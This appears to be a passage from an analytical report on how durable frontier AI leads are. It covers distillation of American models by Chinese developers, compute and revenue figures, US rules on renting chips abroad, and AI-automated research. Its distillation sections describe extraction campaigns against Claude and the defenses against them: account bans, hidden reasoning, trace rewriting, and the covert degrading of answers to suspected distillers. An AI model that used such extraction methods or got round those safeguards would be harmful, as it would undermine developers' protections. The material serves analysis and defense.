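Filtering the teacher's answers loosens this limit a little. If a teacher solves a problem 30 percent of the time, ten independent attempts have a 97 percent chance of including at least one correct solution. A developer that keeps only the correct solutions trains the student on better work than the teacher usually does. A developer can also combine several teachers with different strengths. But filtering requires answers that someone can check, and it doesn't help with problems that no teacher ever solves.

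To surpass the model it distills from, a follower needs reinforcement learning, which it has to pay for itself. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argues that reasoning across many kinds of tasks typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning. This is especially plausible for long tasks, because a student model that has seen only successful attempts gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Distillation therefore cuts the cost of catching up mainly in the stages before reinforcement learning, and the share of the cost it can save may shrink as developers move more compute into reinforcement learning.

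Small student models also lose breadth. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities, and notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling facts. A developer that distills heavily may also be optimizing for a few benchmarks, which would make its model look closer to the frontier than it is.

The evidence is mixed on how far a distilled skill spreads to other fields. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes experiments that suggest it spreads widely. Student models that learned from a frontier model's reasoning got better at biology and hacking even when the training examples contained little about either. Kimi K3's results suggest a narrower spread, if Moonshot did train it on Claude's outputs. K3 came close to the leaders on general indices but was far behind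 them on ExploitBench. Both could be true, since a student may improve in a field it wasn't taught and still be far behind its teacher there.

Developers can't distill a model until they can access it, and leaders can hold their best models back. Once a model is out, collecting its answers takes hardly any time. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Most of a distiller's lag must come from the training that follows.

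### The record of use

Chinese developers distill American models, but people disagree about how much they do it and whether it is theft. In that February disclosure, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms of service by collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and its answer. It attributed only about 150,000 of them to DeepSeek, which it said used some to have Claude score answers for reinforcement learning. It attributed 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, and said both companies focused on coding and the use of software tools.

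In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillation lets foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In September, Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave figures for five. The observation periods differ, so a daily average is the fairer comparison.

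| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges came to 100 billion tokens, they averaged about 7,700 tokens each. At that length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total roughly 1.2 trillion tokens, which would be a very large amount of fine-tuning data and about 8 percent of the text that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

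But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved some of those answers for training. It says Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If that is right, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service might sometimes have been testing Claude. Testers who ran the downloaded weights themselves or used an independent host would have avoided the problem.

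On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies also pointed out, fairly, that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of distilled data. But 4 billion tokens at $50 per million would have added only $200,000, so the omission matters more because distillation let DeepSeek avoid research than because of what the data cost.

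The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, saying that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness." China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

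Chinese documents support the claim that the practice is common. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for the November story that AsiaOne carried. In one paper, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In another, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, to teach a smaller model to organize such teams. In the government documents, officials encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but they don't tell companies to use American models.

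Most of the accusers have something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models that compete with those of the companies they accuse. Anthropic also supports chip export controls, and argued in February that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models and so doesn't show that the controls have failed. Critics quoted in *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* see the accusations as an attempt to win tighter regulation of Chinese rivals. They also find it hypocritical for AI developers, which commonly train on copyrighted work, to object when others train on their outputs. None of this makes the counts wrong, and they are specific enough for the accused companies to contest in detail.

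The larger problem is that a count of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the student model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures show how large a role distillation plays in China's AI sector. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which calls for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure the gain. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

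ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is the nearest thing to a comparison group. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower as a result. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that several smaller Chinese developers that Anthropic has accused of distillation have since passed ByteDance. Epoch AI also guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro got less ability from its compute than its size would suggest. We would expect this if distillation explained much of the other developers' efficiency. But ByteDance is only one company, the ban was reported secondhand, and xAI's Grok 4 shows that a developer can use compute inefficiently for other reasons.

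### Whether blocking works

Leading developers' three main defenses are blocking suspicious requests, hiding the reasoning that student models learn most from, and making repeated attempts expensive. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that early evidence shows a fall of around 90 to 99 percent in the data distillers collect. Its models now show users a summary of their reasoning. The company has reportedly banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and its filter reportedly blocks fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. Since late September, it has also charged for blocked requests.

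OpenAI has also focused on protecting hidden reasoning. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

A more aggressive approach is to make a model's outputs less useful for training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh et al., 2026) studies ways to do this by rewriting a teacher model's reasoning. The US advisory suggests that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that every wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers with no way of knowing.

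Milder defenses have drawbacks as well. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who were paying for trillions of tokens. O’Shei argues that hiding a model’s reasoning also hurts ordinary users, who need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that companies have to trade off preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

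Even a 99 percent cut may leave enough tokens for distillation. If Alibaba's 1.2 trillion tokens fell by 90 to 99 percent, 12 to 120 billion would remain. That is at least three times what it took to distill R1, and the upper end exceeds MiniMax's 100 billion, which Lambert thinks could meaningfully improve a model. However, the estimate counts every token in an exchange, and reasoning makes up only part of that, so the useful remainder could be much smaller.

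The defenses do seem to slow developers down. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters in November that they had slowed the company's work (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and one of Reuters' sources partly blamed tougher safeguards. These accounts are anonymous, and the new US rules on renting chips abroad give both companies another reason for delay.

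Distillers have also responded by changing teachers. Zhipu first tried to learn hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable, whose safeguards were stronger, then gave up and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's top model. Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's latest models. By early December, Chinese developers were rushing to distill Gemini, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Faisal (2026) adds in *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* that Google has started banning suspicious accounts and is preparing further measures.

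Blocking therefore works only as well as the defenses of the least protected model near the frontier. Each leader pays for its own defenses, but much of the benefit goes to the other leaders, because a distiller that gives up on one model can go to the next. Meanwhile, the leader with the weakest defenses gets the distillers' money. A common standard would solve this, and Anthropic has been sharing information about attacks with other developers. Governments could also deter distillation. Just Security wants the US to sanction the companies involved, because blocked accounts alone don't change their incentives. However, Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, points out that existing export controls don't cover distillation, and Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* doubts that the US can stop it.

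Even if the leaders stopped all distillation of their own models, smaller followers could still distill the strongest open-weight models, just as R1 was distilled into Qwen, because nobody can block access to an open-weight model after its release. But those models are several months behind the leaders' models, and would be further behind if their developers depend on the leaders' outputs.

The new defenses have not yet had a visible effect on the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights in November, but Moonshot probably collected much of its training data before Anthropic and OpenAI tightened access. Kimi K4 and GLM-5.5 will be a better test. If they arrive on the usual schedule and no further behind the frontier than before, either blocking has failed or distillation mattered less than the accusers believe. If they fall well behind, it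 will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from losing access to the leaders' models and how much from the chip rules.

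## Whether the leaders can keep outspending the rest

Distillation may let a follower get several times more out of its compute, but how far it lags behind the leaders still depends on how much compute each side has. Gundlach and colleagues assume that leaders multiply their training budgets by 3.57 every year while the follower's budget stays constant. The case for entrenchment assumes that the developers with the most customers can always pay for the next increase in compute. Both arguments depend on the leaders continuing to find chips and money, and both assume that followers can rent any chip they can afford.

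### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent what they need from cloud companies. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using for research, training and inference in December 2025.

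| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | OpenAI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 1.1-fold |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 1.5-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 1.8-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 2.8-fold |

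The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because it isn't clear how either company divides its chips between frontier AI, advertising and outside customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only US developers so far, so the table can't show how far behind Chinese developers are.

The differences among these five are modest. With effective compute growing 14-fold a year, even SpaceXAI's 2.8-fold disadvantage amounts to less than five months under the lag formula.

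The five together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 16 million were running by then, which would put their share at 38 percent. The other chips probably ran recommendation systems, image and biology models, smaller developers' language models and open-weight models. Followers have so far been able to rent from a large pool of chips, and the owners have been willing to rent to rivals. Google supplies Anthropic, and SpaceX rents data center capacity to both Google and Anthropic. Korinek and Vipra worry that integrated companies will deny competitors compute, but that hasn't happened among the US developers.

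### From revenue to compute and back

*An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better models bring in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute produces better models. Anthropic's 2026 figures fit this well. The first-quarter revenue figure comes from *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026), and the later ones come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The compute figures for the first two quarters are press reports that Epoch AI cites.

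| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute spending | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.8 billion | About $3 billion | 63% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | About $6 billion | 52% |
| Third | $17 billion | Almost $10 billion | 59% |

Anthropic's revenue rose 3.5-fold in two quarters, and its compute spending rose 3.3-fold. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts its annualized compute spending at close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI spends even more on compute. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the total for 2026 would be $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure.

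Few other developers have as much revenue to reinvest as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their combined revenue was running at $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. You and Bye note that every other company that mainly develops models was below $1 billion. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of what the two leaders earn from AI, and some of that income comes indirectly through cloud services and advertising. The Decoder reports that the two leaders take 89 percent of the revenue of a group of 34 AI start-ups.

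The revenue split between the two leaders is less reliable than their combined total. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison.

The 2025 accounts of two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, show how a small revenue base affects a research budget. Epoch AI's figures cover nine months at MiniMax and six at Z.ai, and the table scales them up to a full year. The Anthropic figures come from press reports and are less certain.

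| Developer | Research compute in 2025 | Anthropic's advantage | Research compute relative to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.1 billion | | 0.9 times |
| Z.ai | $370 million | 11-fold | 6.8 times |
| MiniMax | $190 million | 22-fold | 2.7 times |

The formula would give lags of about 11 and 14 months for ratios of 11 and 22. CAISI measured a lag of only six months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, so Z.ai must have been getting much more out of its compute, through copying, distillation or its own methods.

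Anthropic's revenue more than covered its research compute, although it had plenty of other costs. Z.ai spent nearly seven times its revenue, so investors paid for most of its research. A follower in that position can match a leader's budget growth only while investors keep funding it.

### Where the loop runs into a ceiling

A developer can't outgrow the world's chip supply forever. Epoch AI gives a simple example. Suppose that two developers hold 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. They grow a third faster than the total, so after t years their share is

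share = 20% × (4/3)^t

| Year | The two developers' share | Growth in everyone else's compute that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 63% | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3-fold |

By the end of the fifth year, the two developers in the example hold a little over 80 percent of the world total, and seven months later they would need every chip in the world. Epoch AI calls the example naive, but the starting point is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together held 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025. The world total may be growing more slowly than the example assumes. Epoch AI reported in November that the total had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, two developers that kept quadrupling would reach 80 percent in a little over three years.

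In the same calculation, everyone else's compute growth slows years before the leaders' does (right-hand column), because the leaders take a growing share of each year's new chips. Some followers could still expand their compute quickly by taking chips from other uses, such as recommendation systems, but they would be bidding against the richest buyers in the industry.

Once the leaders hold most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling the total every year, chip buyers would have to multiply their spending by about 2.7 each year, assuming hardware keeps improving by 49 percent a year. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to be around $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1 percent of world output. Three more years of growth at that pace would bring it to about $19 trillion, or roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes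 that this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Chip owners' finances are already stretched. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the big cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026, and that even this wouldn't buy enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June that the five largest owners' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw down savings to keep building.

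Chip production is still accelerating, though. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025. Even if spending stayed flat at the ceiling in Epoch AI's example, progress would continue, because the stock of chips would still grow for years and developers would still improve their methods.

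### Losses and slowing sales

The loop could also break before the chips run out, if customers stop spending more. Both leaders had a weaker autumn.

Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, down from 144 percent in the second, and a $974 million operating profit turned into a $567 million operating loss. The loss means little, because it includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The cost of compute is a more serious problem. Anthropic had to buy some compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals, and its adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 percent. Price cuts and discounts on newer models reduced revenue by about $600 million.

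Growth of 47 percent a quarter would still be almost fivefold a year, faster than Anthropic's compute spending is growing. Blodget argues that growth slowed much more sharply than the quarterly figure suggests, with hardly any between July and September. A rough check supports this. Anthropic had reportedly reached an annual rate of $65 billion, or $5.4 billion a month, by the end of July, and its average for the whole quarter was only slightly higher, at $5.7 billion a month.

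OpenAI's figures look worse. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its internal target. The report partly attributes this to GPT-6.2's poor reception. OpenAI reportedly expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts OpenAI's operating loss for the last quarter at $13.5 billion.

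Two flat months are a short record, and they followed a quarter in which OpenAI's revenue grew 50 percent. OpenAI says that it is "rapidly growing" and that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. Annualized revenue is also an informal measure that each company calculates in its own way.

Still, if OpenAI's revenue stayed at $50 billion and it tripled its compute spending again in 2027, it would spend $150 billion on compute. Even with no other costs, that would leave a $100 billion shortfall, which its $130 billion in cash could cover only once.

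Both companies have also promised to buy compute in advance. Anthropic's commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, total $895 billion, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, as 박 reports in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. Long contracts protect the leaders' supply of chips if demand keeps growing, but become a heavy burden if it doesn't.

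Anthropic is in a better position to wait than OpenAI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had positive cash flow in the first half of the year. It then raised another $81 billion by going public in November. In August, before the slowdown, Epoch AI used Anthropic as a case study and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the growth of frontier compute. That still looks right for Anthropic but is doubtful for OpenAI.

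None of this shows that followers with little money are gaining. Sunk-cost theory predicts heavy losses among the leaders, since rivals in markets with large sunk costs spend nearly their whole margin competing with each other. Forlini describes pressure on OpenAI from Anthropic, from Google, whose Neon model has been gaining market share, and from Amazon, which has just released Ergo. All three are at least as rich as OpenAI. Weak sales could change which companies lead without enlarging the group of possible leaders.

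### The US rule on renting chips abroad

Money isn't enough for a follower that can't legally get the chips. Since October 2022, the US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Chinese companies got around this by renting chips in other countries. For example, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia.

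The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, targets this route. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Companies that rent chips only to run commercial recommendation systems are exempt.

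Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip power that US export rules use, at one data center or across several that work together as one. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same rating. On 760 of them, the same run would have taken about five months instead of 55 days, and V3 is small by late-2026 standards. The rule would allow experiments and serving a modest number of users, but not training a model the size of Kimi K3.

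Data centers that already supply more than the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for US companies that operate there. The exception keeps the leaders' overseas data centers supplied, while the license requirements make it harder to divert chips to Chinese customers.

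The rule could increase Chinese developers' lag by slowing their releases. People familiar with Moonshot told reporters that the time between its major releases, usually six months, could grow to 12 months or longer if it lost all its overseas compute. Since a lag grows until the next release, a developer's average lag is its lag on release day plus half the time between releases. If Moonshot's models are three months behind on release, its average lag is six months if it releases every six months and nine months if it releases every 12. Releases from other Chinese companies would normally fill some of the wait, but the rule affects all of these companies at once.

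Those accounts are anonymous, and they describe a total loss of access, which hasn't happened. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. But in late November the company released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says matches models with 2 to 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm that, some of the lost compute was replaceable, at least for one generation of models.

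The remaining option is Chinese-made chips. The rule makes these harder to get too, because it limits how chip factories abroad can accept advanced designs from Chinese companies, which pushes those companies toward factories in China. DeepSeek plans to buy at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend chips. Even if each one matched an H100, 160,000 would equal 13 percent of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, or 8 percent of the TPU capacity that Broadcom shipped in one quarter of 2026. DeepSeek is only one buyer, though, and China's total output will decide how far domestic chips can replace rented ones.

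Some of the compute that Chinese companies give up will probably go to the leaders. The Business Times reports that data centers in Asia have begun approaching US clients to replace Chinese demand. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, though weaker growth in AI sales may have contributed.

### If the leaders slow down first

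The lag formula assumes steady growth, so it needs adjusting for a slowdown. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's effective compute. Both have been increasing their raw compute fivefold a year, and better algorithms multiply their effective compute by a further 2.8 each year. The leader then hits the ceiling, and its raw compute grows only 2.6-fold a year, as fast as the world's. The outcome depends on how fast the follower's raw compute grows after that.

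| Growth in the follower's raw compute | Lag at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still fivefold | 10 months | 10 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| Slows to 2.6-fold as well | 10 months | 13 months | 14 months | 14 months |
| Slows to 1.5-fold (a fixed budget) | 10 months | 16 months | 21 months | 24 months |

If the leader slows down and a follower keeps its old pace, the follower catches up after about three and a half years. The lag in months stays the same for most of the first year, because the follower is still working through levels that the leader reached before slowing down. If both slow together, the lag in months grows even though the follower still has a tenth of the leader's compute, because it is the same number of steps behind and each step takes longer. The gap in ECI points would stay the same.

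The effect on followers therefore depends on what causes the slowdown. If chip production is the limit, the squeeze in Epoch AI's example reaches the followers first, and the last two rows are more likely than the first. If the leaders run short of money instead, they will stop bidding for chips, chip rents will fall, and a follower with its own income can keep growing. Meta is the clearest candidate because advertising pays for its compute. Start-ups that depend on investors would probably run short of funding at the same time as OpenAI. Lower rents abroad would do little to help a Chinese developer that can't rent more than 760 H100s in one place.

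## Whether AI that does AI research makes a lead grow

In the lag formula, better algorithms multiply effective compute by the same factor every year. That would no longer hold if AI did the research. A leader could run more and better AI researchers than its followers, find algorithmic gains faster, and use those gains to build even better AI researchers.

### When progress feeds on itself

With a fixed number of chips, a method that halves the compute needed for each task doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Progress speeds up only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the amount of research each improvement takes.

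Whether AI that does AI research speeds up its own progress depends on what economists call the return to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research. If r is 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice the total research, and twice as many AI researchers finish it in the same time as before. If r is 0.5, it takes four times the total, so each doubling takes twice as long as the previous one. If r is 1.5, it takes only 1.6 times the total, and each doubling takes 21 percent less time. Progress therefore accelerates only if r is greater than 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues from the historical record that r could well be above 1 once AI has automated AI research. This acceleration would come from better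 software and need no additional chips.

To see what this does to a six-month lead, suppose that two developers have the same number of chips and never learn from each other, and that the leader automates its research six months before the follower. Efficiency at first grows 2.8-fold a year, the cautious rate used in the lag formula. After t years of automated research, a developer's efficiency has multiplied by

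[1 − (1 − 1/r) × 1.03t]^(−r/(r − 1)),

where 1.03 is the natural logarithm of 2.8. When r is exactly 1, the expression becomes e^(1.03t).

| Return to research (r) | Leader's advantage in efficiency after 0.5 years | After 1.5 years | After 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 1 | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 1.07 | 1.7-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.5-fold | 11-fold |

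The follower is six months behind in every row because it follows the same growth path six months later, but the advantage those six months give the leader varies. A 1.7-fold advantage corresponds to 1 or 2 points on the ECI, and an 11-fold advantage corresponds to 5 to 10. With r at 1.5, the formula reaches infinity after 2.9 years, so some limit would have to stop the growth before then. The follower would hit the same limit six months later, so the lead could be very large but brief.

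Unequal compute makes a lead last longer. Consider a leader and a follower that start together, where the follower has half the chips and halving the number of AI researchers halves the speed of progress. The follower takes twice as long to reach each level of efficiency, so its lag grows by six months a year whatever r is. After 2.5 years, the leader is 1.6 times as efficient as the follower if r is 0.5, and 65 times as efficient if r is 1.5.

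### Estimates of the return

Tadepalli collects published estimates of r and adds a new one. The last column below shows whether progress would speed up, using the same arithmetic as before.

| What the estimate covers | r | Range | Time each doubling takes, relative to the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
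| Computer vision, another study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |

Eth and Davidson's own range is 1 to 4. Tadepalli's figure is the ratio of the logarithms of two growth rates. The compute needed for a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold, so the ratio is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. Four of the five estimates are above 1, but four of the five ranges include values below it. At 1.07, a six-month lead would hardly change in value for years, as the table of leads shows.

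Tadepalli adds a second condition, that the share of research tasks only people can do must shrink fast enough that people don't hold up progress. Earlier models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than a star scientist, which is hard to believe. Some tasks are beyond a weak model however many copies a company runs, so people have to do them. Using METR's time horizons, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The central estimate for this condition is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. The 49 percent describes the spread of the published evidence and isn't a probability.

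*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the threshold for self-sustaining progress at a 15 percent increase in research productivity for each point a model gains on the ECI. Engineers at Anthropic said in spring 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI coding tools, so the increase was about 9 percent per point. The true figure is probably lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. It therefore appears to be below the threshold today, though it seems to be rising.

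### How much research AI does now

AI companies already use AI for much of their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher used over $600 of coding-agent output a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

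Epoch AI finds that coding-agent spending by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month. That agrees with OpenAI's statement in July that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, or doubled about every 27 days. This growth can't continue for long, because another year of monthly doubling would bring the median researcher's spending to about $2.5 million a day.

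Spending on agents measures research input but is weak evidence of research output. OpenAI says that people still decide what to work on and which results to pursue, and that they stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its models, but that a model can't yet design and build its successor alone.

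Evidence on results is scarcer. According to Globaia's summary, METR's October assessment found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup, mostly by helping human researchers.

With the leaders moving twice as fast, a developer that was four months behind in November 2025 and kept its old pace would have been about eight months behind a year later. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind in early November 2026. Either the followers sped up too, or they learned more from the leaders.

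### AI judgment about experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well a model decides what experiment to run next and what to conclude from it, a skill that coding benchmarks miss. It used eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The model under test proposed experiments, and a separate agent, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same rules, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

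Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), typically reaching a comparable score with less than half the compute. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, instead of every 14 months as before.

This acceleration makes a lead of the same length more valuable. When efficiency doubled every 14 months, a developer six months ahead could get 1.3 times as much out of its experiments as a rival. With a doubling every three months, it gets four times as much. The open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 0.59 on the same scale, about a quarter of Opus 5.5's score, as one would expect of a model six months behind.

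Two results suggest that the change is smaller than it looks. Final scores, measured without regard to how much compute a model used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. Opus 5.5 finished just 14 percent ahead of the experts on that measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI-written solutions, none contained a new idea, and the best runs tuned or combined published methods.

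The tasks were also easier to check than most real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by half or more, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. They didn't test whether models can choose problems worth solving.

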